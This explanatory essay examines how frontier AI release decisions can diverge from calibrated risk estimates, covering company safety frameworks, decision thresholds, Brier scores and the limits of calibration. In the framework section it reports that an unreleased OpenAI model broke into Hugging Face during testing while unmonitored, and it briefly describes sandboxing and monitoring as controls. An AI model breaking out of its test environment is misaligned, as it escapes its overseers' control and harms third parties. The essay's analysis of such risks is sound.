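# How AI release decisions can depart from calibrated risk estimates

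## How a frontier AI release decision is made

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models. Before releasing one, they have to judge whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or by acting outside human control. A go/no-go decision is the choice to proceed with, hold back or restrict a model's training, internal use or release. Since 2023, the larger companies have published frameworks that describe how they will make these decisions.

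Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model involves three separate steps: estimating the risk, setting a limit on it, and making the final decision. OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in the summer of 2026 is a useful example because the company announced each step.

In 2026, OpenAI changed both its risk estimate for Astra and its decision about the model within a month, while its risk limit stayed the same. The limit came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at the Critical level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical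 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, more tests had persuaded the company that the model did meet the threshold, and it attached stronger safeguards to the coming release.

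Strictly, a risk estimate is a stated probability, or expected amount, of a defined harm over a defined period. The August finding was only an input to such an estimate, because it concerned what Astra could do and not how likely anyone was to be harmed. That likelihood depends heavily on safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model of a given ability: training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering and monitoring its use, restricting who has access, running it in a sealed environment, and protecting its files from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once these are in place. A model that would be reckless to release without safeguards may be tolerable with good ones, which is why many go/no-go decisions approve a release with conditions.

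### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The limit can take several forms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sorted them by what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and puts stricter duties on their providers. A developer can forecast training compute early and measure it easily, but it is a poor measure of danger. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

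A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people with no more than an undergraduate science degree. Ability is a better guide to risk than compute, and testers can examine it before release.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. For AI, it might be a rule that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk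 of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely express risk thresholds in words alone.

In principle, companies should base release decisions on a risk threshold, because the concern is harm. But AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommended using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses that map to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to release a particular model. American nuclear regulators similarly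 use risk thresholds to determine what safety measures are adequate.

Capability thresholds don't remove the uncertainty in risk estimates, because a threshold is only as good as the assumptions linking it to harm, and those assumptions rest on the same estimates. Thresholds do let the company make its guesses earlier, before it has a finished model and a launch date.

Koessler and colleagues noted that a fixed risk threshold may prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but may also give people an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. When the threshold can't be changed, pressure to release a model shifts to the risk estimate. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

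At the time, no frontier company appeared to have a clear risk threshold, although sixteen companies had promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting, and companies increasingly chose capabilities.

### Who estimates, who advises and who decides

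The published frameworks differ considerably in what they commit a company to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies whose policies cover accountability and policy updates. Only eight of those policies include conditions for halting development.

Anthropic is one of the eight, though its conditions have since become narrower. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that commitment. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with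 novel ones, AI systems placed where they could commit catastrophic sabotage, and the automation of research in key fields, above all AI research itself. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay models capable enough to cross the research threshold if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

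Anthropic bases its release decisions on a document it calls a Risk Report. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues, usually joined by some outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. Normally they only have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. They need explicit approval from both when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline such as the models already available.

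Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, although it promises to publish a separate analysis for any public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. The two officers who apply the policy also propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of internal experts reviews both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership approves or rejects. The board's Safety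 and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document for laws such as the AI Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, the company comes closer to a risk estimate in the strict sense, because it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI gave two reasons: Astra might reach the Critical level, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before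 continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and added that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by late November.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's interim practice. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

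- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, sealed computing environments with no live internet access. It leans on containment here because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, that is, on the model behaving as its makers intend.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so the weight shifts to alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.
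- **External deployment.** The model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

At each stage, reviewers ask whether the protections, taken together, are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. A public release is the last in a series of go/no-go decisions, and the Hugging Face breach shows that the earlier ones carry risk too. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. The post is less specific about who decides. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Optional review gives the group less power than a required sign-off would. Since November, four outside organisations have also been working as embedded assessors, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

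The third framework, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. At these levels, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, set below some of the critical levels, cover harm that would be significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. A model that reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level counts as acceptable. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must assess the residual risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before external deployment. For the levels that concern AI research, they must do the same before high-risk internal use. The decision then belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name, so an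 outsider cannot tell from the framework who advises, who decides or who could refuse.

All three companies have adopted capability thresholds, but they still have to judge the risk once a model has crossed one. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", Google for an "acceptable level" of residual risk, and OpenAI for risks to be "sufficiently" minimised. None of them sets a numerical limit comparable to aviation's one in a billion, so how strict the limit is in practice depends on the people who apply it.

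### Three routes to a distorted decision

Suppose a company has declared that it will not release a model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack within a year. Its assessors are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and they put the chance for a new model at 3 in 1,000. Given this estimate and its declared limit, the company should hold the model back, or add safeguards and estimate again. If it releases the model unchanged, the distortion is the gap between that decision and the one its estimate and limit required. This gap can arise in three ways.

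Assessors who know what decision an estimate of 3 will lead to may write 0.9 instead. This is a shaded estimate, meaning one that somebody has raised or lowered because of the decision it will trigger. Assessors can shade an estimate without lying, by choosing the more convenient assumption at each uncertain step, such as how many attackers would try or how well the filters would hold. An assessor who wants a halt can also inflate the number.

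The company may instead keep its estimate at 3 in 1,000 and change the limit. It may reinterpret its limit of 1 in 1,000 as covering only the risk added on top of rival models, or issue a new version of its policy with a higher figure. A shifted threshold is a limit that someone reinterprets or rewrites once the likely result is known. Whether such a change is an honest correction depends on when and why the company made it, and the new wording alone won't settle that. Anthropic reworked its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and explained that the idea had been hard to define precisely. Google may reset an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

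The last route is an override, in which the chief executive releases the model even though the estimate stays at 3 and the limit at 1. There may be decent reasons for doing so, and Koessler and colleagues left room for them when they declined to make risk thresholds the sole basis of a decision. An override still departs from the declared rule, but it is easy to spot because the recorded estimate and limit don't match the decision, whereas they would match if someone had shaded the estimate or shifted the threshold.

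A wrong estimate is a separate problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If that explanation is complete, the decision followed from a bad estimate, and better forecasting would have helped. Better forecasting does much less for a company whose forecasts are sound but whose decisions don't follow from them.

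## The difference between a calibrated estimate and a decision threshold

Assessors estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, and their estimates can be checked against outcomes over enough cases. The people who set the decision threshold judge how much risk is acceptable in exchange for the model's benefits, which can't be determined from data about past harms. Statisticians and doctors worked out how to combine probability estimates with thresholds long before AI release decisions arose, and most of the mathematics is simple arithmetic.

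### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines forecasts as calibrated when, for every stated probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given that forecast. Nobody can judge a single forecast this way, because 3% may have been an accurate estimate of the risk even if the event happens.

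Meteorologists often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and higher is worse. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of harm scores 0.0009 if there is no harm and 0.9409 if there is.

In 1973 Murphy split the score into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

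Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping cases that received the same forecast. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency, so despite the term's name, a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is the frequency across all cases. It is high when the forecaster gives different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster judged on the same cases.

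Suppose we knew what would have happened if a company had released 1,000 models. Twenty would have caused serious harm, a base rate of 2%. Of these, 3 were among 600 low-risk models (0.5%), 3 among 200 medium-risk models (1.5%) and 14 among 200 high-risk models (7%). The honest forecaster below gives each group's rate as its estimate. The base-rate forecaster always says 2%, and the halving forecaster halves every honest estimate. The scores are in thousandths, and uncertainty is 19.60 throughout.

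| Forecaster | Low-risk models | Medium-risk models | High-risk models | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7% | 0 | 0.64 | 18.96 |
| Base-rate | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 19.60 |
| Halving | 0.25% | 0.75% | 3.5% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 19.22 |

The base-rate forecaster gives every model a 2% chance of causing harm. It is perfectly calibrated because exactly 2% of the models do cause harm, but a company that relies on it has no reason to treat any model differently from any other. Siegert calls such a forecaster "uninformed".

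The halving forecaster gets a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster despite being badly calibrated, because the halved numbers still rank the models correctly. They are also easier to fix, since anyone who discovers the halving can double them. No correction will turn a constant 2% into a useful forecast, because, as the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

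Detecting the halving takes a long record, though. The three Brier scores lie within about 3% of one another, because harm is rare and most of each score comes from uncertainty in the outcomes. Assessors also tend to give each case a different probability, so whoever checks their calibration has to pool similar forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that without pooling, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look miscalibrated on a sample of any size.

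### Deriving the limit

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if no harm occurs and a loss H if harm does occur. Measure both against holding the model back, which counts as zero. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of releasing is:

(1 − p) × B − p × H = B − p × (B + H)

If releasing a model has probability p of causing harm H and otherwise brings benefit B, the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pH. This is positive when p is below B/(B + H), so the company should release the model below that threshold and hold it back above it. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, then B = 1, H = 99 and the threshold is 1%. Releasing a model with a 0.5% chance of harm then has an expected value of +0.5, and releasing one with a 3% chance has an expected value of −2.

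Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents the classic model by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B and H swap roles between the two settings because treating a patient corresponds to holding a model back. The doctor's B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, which corresponds to the loss a company avoids by holding back a dangerous model. The doctor's H is the harm of treating a healthy person, which corresponds to the benefit a company gives up by holding back a safe model.

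A full analysis would put a value on four outcomes: releasing a safe model, releasing a dangerous one, holding back a safe one and holding back a dangerous one. But *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* notes that an analysis with all four values is equivalent to one with a single threshold. Two people can disagree about every value and still make the same decisions if their values imply the same threshold. A company can therefore declare a threshold without publicly putting a value on a mass-casualty attack, although anyone can work out the ratio of H to B from the threshold.

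### Implied thresholds

An outsider can use the same arithmetic to infer from a release decision how heavily a company weighs harm against benefit. If a company following the rule releases a model at an estimated risk of 3%, its limit must be at least 3%, so it weighs the harm at no more than 97/3, or about 32, times the benefit. A declared limit of 1% corresponds to a weight of 99, about three times as much.

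The implied threshold is the limit that would make the company's decisions consistent with its risk estimates. A single release gives only a lower bound on that threshold. If the company releases a model at an estimated risk of 3% and later holds back a similar model at 5%, the implied threshold is between 3% and 5%, and the implied weight on harm is between 19 and 32.

The thresholds people use can be far from the ones their own beliefs support. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when health professionals would start treating suspected tuberculosis. In Rwanda, 28 professionals gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, while calculations from the harms and benefits put it between 2.7% and 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 professionals gave 25%, against calculated values of 2.0% to 5.9%. Taken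 literally, a threshold of 52.5% implies that failing to treat someone with tuberculosis, an often lethal disease, is slightly less bad than treating someone who doesn't have it.

De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the gap between professionals' thresholds and the calculated ones arises from how people combine the facts. Ignorance of the facts doesn't seem to be the cause, because when researchers put the professionals' own guesses about outcomes into the formula, they got thresholds close to those from published figures. Regret may be part of it, because doctors seem to mind a death they cause more than one they fail to prevent. But including cost and regret raised the calculated Rwandan threshold only from 2.8% to 11.9%.

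Those intuitive thresholds were answers to a direct question, but one study in the review, by Boyles and colleagues in South Africa, inferred thresholds from clinicians' choices for hypothetical patients with HIV. The implied threshold for treating hospital patients with possible tuberculosis was 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable. Some of that difference is reasonable, since waiting is more dangerous for a sicker patient. But a threshold inferred from one kind of case is weak evidence about the threshold for another, and comparing a company's decisions on cyberattack risk with its decisions on biological weapons could mislead in the same way.

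### Why the rule is optimal when forecasts are calibrated

If forecasts are calibrated, no rule that relies on the forecast alone can do better than releasing below B/(B + H). To prove this, take all the models with some forecast c. Because the forecasts are calibrated, a share c of these models would cause harm. The company has nothing but the forecast to go on, so it can't tell the models in this group apart. It can only choose what share q of them to release, which could be all, none, or some picked by lottery. The average value per model in the group is:

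q × [B − c × (B + H)]

The company does best by releasing every model in the group if c is below B/(B + H), where the bracket is positive, and none if c is above it, where the bracket is negative. The total value is the sum over all the groups, and the company can choose for each group separately, so the best choice in each group gives the best total.

With B = 1 and H = 99, a company that uses the honest forecaster releases the 600 low-risk models. It gains 597 from the safe ones and loses 3 × 99 from the others, for a total of 300. A company that uses the base-rate forecaster gets a forecast of 2% for every model and releases none, for a total of zero. Zero is the best it can do with that forecast, because releasing every model would give a total of −1,000.

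According to Bairaktari and colleagues, forecasts are calibrated if and only if people who act on them as true probabilities could never have gained, in any decision task, by systematically swapping one action for another. The gain they missed is called swap regret. The proof above covers a wider set of alternatives, which includes every rule that assigns decisions to forecasts, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) measures regret against that set.

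The halving forecaster illustrates the difference. Its forecasts of 0.25% and 0.75% both fall below 1%, so a company using it releases 800 models and ends up with 200 instead of 300. The company would get zero if it changed all its releases to holds, and −1,000 if it changed all its holds to releases, so its swap regret at this limit is zero. But it would recover the missing 100 by releasing at 0.25% and holding at 0.75%. An auditor who checked only whether the releases were worthwhile as a group would miss this loss.

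### The option to delay

A company can also wait, improve its safeguards and then release. Suppose that waiting costs D in lost benefit and that the new safeguards cut the probability of harm from p to r × p. The expected value of delaying is:

B − D − r × p × (B + H)

Suppose the delay reduces the benefit by 15% (D = 0.15) and cuts the risk to a quarter of its original level (r = 0.25), with B and H as before.

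| Probability of harm | Release now | Delay, then release | Hold for good | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0 | Release now |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 | Delay |
| 3% | −2.00 | 0.10 | 0 | Delay |
| 5% | −4.00 | −0.40 | 0 | Hold for good |

There are now two thresholds instead of one. The company should release the model immediately only if p is below D/[(1 − r) × (B + H)], which is 0.2% here, and abandon it only if p is above (B − D)/[r × (B + H)], which is 3.4%. Between these thresholds, it should delay. This middle range exists as long as the share of the benefit lost by delaying is smaller than the share of the risk removed.

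The option of waiting can change the decision for models on either side of a threshold. If a company could only release a model now or withhold it, it would have to withhold one at 3%, but that model becomes worth releasing after some work. A model at 0.5% passes a 1% limit, yet releasing it now is a mistake if better safeguards are cheap and quick. A company can keep strictly to a declared threshold and still release too early, because the threshold doesn't account for that option.

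Delay can also give a company time to gather information. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, also derived two thresholds, between which a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. As de Rooij and colleagues explain, a test is only useful if its result could change the decision. Suppose an evaluation flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. If a company's limit is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, it should run the evaluation when its estimate is between about 0.11% and 8.3%. Below 0.11%, even a bad result would leave the estimate under 1%, and above 8.3%, even a good result would leave it over 1%. These figures assume that testing has no drawbacks, such as expense or delay. Any drawback narrows the range.

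OpenAI ran more tests on Astra and added stronger safeguards before releasing it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on D and r, and the company usually supplies both numbers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers another way to separate the quality of the evidence from the decision to act on it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates it with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and drives if it looks like rain, but otherwise cycles. Cycling on a day that turns wet is a miss, and driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm. For a company, a miss is releasing a dangerous model, and a false alarm is holding back a safe one.

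*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the two quantities behind these errors, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence from the two kinds of case lies. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes, and observers can move it depending on the consequences of each kind of error. In the simplest version, the evidence from both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity, written d', is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated from behaviour by converting the hit rate and the false alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting the second from the first.

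Suppose a company scores 1,000 models for danger, and 20 of them would cause harm. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so d' is 2. The company holds back any model that scores above its criterion.

| Criterion | Dangerous models released (of 20) | Safe models held back (of 980) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 490 | 445 |
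| 1 | 3.2 | 155 | 510 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | −32 |

The tests are equally good in every row. Moving the decision threshold can reduce either the number of dangerous models released or the number of safe models held back, but only by increasing the other. A company that holds back fewer safe models without better tests must therefore be releasing a larger number of dangerous ones.

The best criterion is the score at which the chance that a model is dangerous reaches B/(B + H). Here B/(B + H) is 1%, and the chance reaches that level at a score of about 0.65. With this criterion, the company releases about 1.8 dangerous models and holds back about 253 safe ones, for a net value of about 552. It holds back so many safe models because the weight is 99 and the tests are this imprecise.

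With better tests, the company could reduce both errors at once. If dangerous models scored 3 on average instead of 2, the best threshold would lead to about 0.8 missed dangers and 101 needless holds. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan treat raising accuracy and choosing a better threshold as two separate ways to improve a diagnosis, and note that many fields use neither.

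### Combining good and bad estimates with right and wrong limits

In the earlier example of 1,000 models and their forecasters, the right limit is 1%. A manager might wrongly set it at 4% because they care too little about harm, or at 0.4% because they care too much.

| Estimates | Limit applied | Models released | Models causing harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1% | 600 | 3 | 300 |
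| Honest | 4% | 800 | 6 | 200 |
| Halved | 1% | 800 | 6 | 200 |
| Halved | 4% | 1,000 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Halved | 0.4% | 600 | 3 | 300 |

The company releases the same 200 models whether its limit is too high or its estimates are too low. Each model carries a 1.5% risk. If the estimates are honest but the limit is 4%, the company knows the risk when it releases them. If the limit is right but the estimates are halved, it believes the risk is 0.75%.

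When both the estimates and the limit are wrong, the errors can compound or cancel out. Halved estimates under a 4% limit let through even the high-risk models, and the result is far worse than the sum of the two separate mistakes. Halved estimates under a 0.4% limit produce the right decisions. This could happen if a manager learned that the assessors' estimates were always low and quietly tightened the company's limit to compensate. Improving the estimates could then make the decisions worse. If the assessors began to report honestly, every estimate would exceed 0.4% and the company would release nothing, so its total would drop from 300 to zero.

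Many errors do not change any release decision. With honest estimates, any limit between 0.5% and 1.5% leads to the same decisions, because no model's estimate falls between those figures. Bias matters when it moves a model's estimate across the limit, and only a very large bias could do that for a model well below or well above it.

### Why decisions alone can't reveal a shaded estimate

Halving every risk estimate and applying a 1% limit always leads to the same release decisions as keeping honest estimates and applying a 2% limit, because half of p is below 1% exactly when p is below 2%. In the example, both policies release the low-risk and medium-risk models and hold back the high-risk ones.

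The equivalence also holds for factors other than two. Dividing every estimate by ten under a 1% limit leads to the same decisions as using honest estimates under a 10% limit. Uneven shading also amounts to a change in the limit, as long as it preserves the order of the estimates. Someone who sees only which models a company released can't tell whether its assessors lowered their numbers, its managers loosened the limit, or the company always thought the harm was 49 times as large as the benefit rather than 99 times.

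Economists call the difficulty of inferring beliefs from choices the identification problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, explains that choices reveal a person's beliefs only if the observer assumes that money is worth the same to that person however events turn out. His example is a woman who gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovering. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose it would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. She would then bet on his recovery like someone with no stake in it who put the chance at 25%, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she was optimistic.

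Tsakas's solution is to infer the woman's belief from her answers to other questions. Suppose her husband has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. She is asked how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Each question takes his recovery or non-recovery as given, so she has no reason to care which treatment he received, and her stake in his recovery doesn't bias her answers. If she says 25% and 56.25%, Bayes' theorem implies that she believes he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. In principle, one could question a company's assessors in a similar way. But the method normally pays people according to the outcome, which is hard to arrange for a catastrophe that may never happen.

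The more direct remedy is to record beliefs and decisions separately. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) collected both in an experiment to separate people who believed the wrong thing from people who acted badly on what they believed, because neither kind of data was enough alone. In real settings, researchers usually have only the decisions. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that researchers know neither the preferences of doctors, judges and managers nor the information those people had, and works out what assumptions would still let a statistical test find errors.

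A shaded estimate does more damage than a looser limit, even when both lead to the same decisions, because other people may rely on the estimate. Suppose a regulator with a limit of 0.4% uses the halving forecaster's reports. It approves all 600 low-risk models because their reported risk is 0.25%, although their true risk of 0.5% is over its limit. If the company had reported honestly and openly used a 2% limit, the regulator could have ignored that limit and applied its own.

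### Objections to the rule

The rule B/(B + H) comes from averaging gains and losses, and many people doubt that averages are a sensible way to decide about catastrophic risks. Averaging suits someone who will face the same gamble many times and can absorb a loss, but a large enough disaster may leave nobody to benefit from later gains. Risks that are tolerable individually also add up. If a company releases 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%.

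The rule can accommodate many of these objections. If a catastrophe would destroy later benefits, those benefits belong in H. When H is 999,999 times B, the limit falls to one in a million. Someone who thinks that one disaster killing a million people is worse than a million separate deaths can also let H grow faster than the number of deaths. To account for accumulated risk, the company can set its limit per year or for a whole series of releases. The rule also has a theoretical defense. According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, no other known theory of choice meets the full set of mathematical axioms for rational decisions. That won't persuade a critic who rejects one of the axioms. A limit of one in a million is also little use to assessors who can't distinguish that risk from one in ten thousand.

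Deep uncertainty makes the decision harder. If assessors can only say that the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, there is no single p to compare with the limit. A cautious company might use the top of the range and hold the model back, because 5% is more than 1%. The proof of optimality would then no longer apply, because it relied on calibrated forecasts, and the implied weight of 32 on harm would lose its exact meaning. The company would still have a risk range separate from its limit, and an outsider could still check the decision against both. Similarly, in medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues mention later versions of the threshold model that replace expected utility with regret, or with theories that combine intuition and deliberation. Doctors using these versions still compare a probability with a threshold.

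Other critics accept the rule but argue, correctly, that forecasters have no authority over the limit. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values in their formula for deciding whether to take blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. A patient who gives the harm of bleeding twice as much weight as another patient does has a threshold twice as high, so two patients with the same risk of a clot can reasonably make opposite choices. Values also affect when scientists should accept a finding. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* gives a formula under which a finding is worth accepting once it is 40% likely to be true, when its benefits if true would be 1.5 times its harms if false.

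Distortion is measured against the limit that the company itself declared, so identifying it doesn't depend on the observer's own values or on knowing the correct limit. If the declared limit is 1%, someone who thinks that is reckless and someone who thinks it is absurdly strict can agree that a release at 3% broke it. The drawback is that a company with a terrible limit shows no distortion as long as it keeps to that limit.

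The estimate also depends on value judgments, because assessors have to decide which harms to count and over what period. They can still estimate the risk honestly if they fix those definitions before they see any results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever definitions permit the release.

The medical case also differs in who bears the harm. The patient who chooses how much weight to give bleeding is the one who risks it, whereas a company that sets its own limit collects much of the benefit of a release while other people bear most of the harm. Its B and H may therefore be very different from theirs.

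## What makes a risk estimate for a frontier model calibrated

Checking whether risk estimates are calibrated requires comparing them with outcomes. There are hardly any outcomes to compare for catastrophes caused by frontier models, because companies release few models and the harms are rare.

Suppose an assessor claims that each release carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If so, the chance that n independent releases all avoid catastrophe is 0.95^n. By convention, statisticians reject a claim when results at least as extreme as those observed would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the claim were true. The chance of no catastrophe is 5.1% over 58 releases and 4.8% over 59, so it takes 59 releases without a catastrophe to reject the 5% estimate, and far more to reject smaller ones.

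| Claimed risk per release | Quiet releases needed to reject it | Chance that 20 releases all pass quietly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 36% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% |

Outcomes can't yet confirm or refute an estimate that each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Someone who began by considering risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely would still give the higher figure a 45% chance after 20 releases without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe in 20 releases wouldn't show whether the estimate was right either, since a 1% risk per release gives an 18% chance of at least one.

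Even 59 is optimistic, because that figure is valid only if the releases are independent and equally risky. Successive models from one company share training methods, safeguards and potential attackers. If 60 releases fell into 12 families whose members always had the same outcome, they would amount to 12 trials, and a 5% risk per trial would produce no incidents more than half the time. Models also become more capable, so the absence of incidents with old models is weak evidence about the next one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes how little data there is on harm that can be traced to AI. The one exception it gives is biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk.

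### Building an estimate from scenarios

When a catastrophe has no track record, assessors can split it into parts they know more about. Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, standard lists of attackers, targets and methods produce 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, favour those with historical precedents and add a few new ones. For each scenario, they then estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

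In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to extort money from companies. An attempt succeeds if the group tricks an employee (40%), gets working malware onto the company's systems (25%) and then reaches something valuable (50%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5% chance of success, or 50 successful attacks a year. At $1 million each, the expected damage is $50 million a year.

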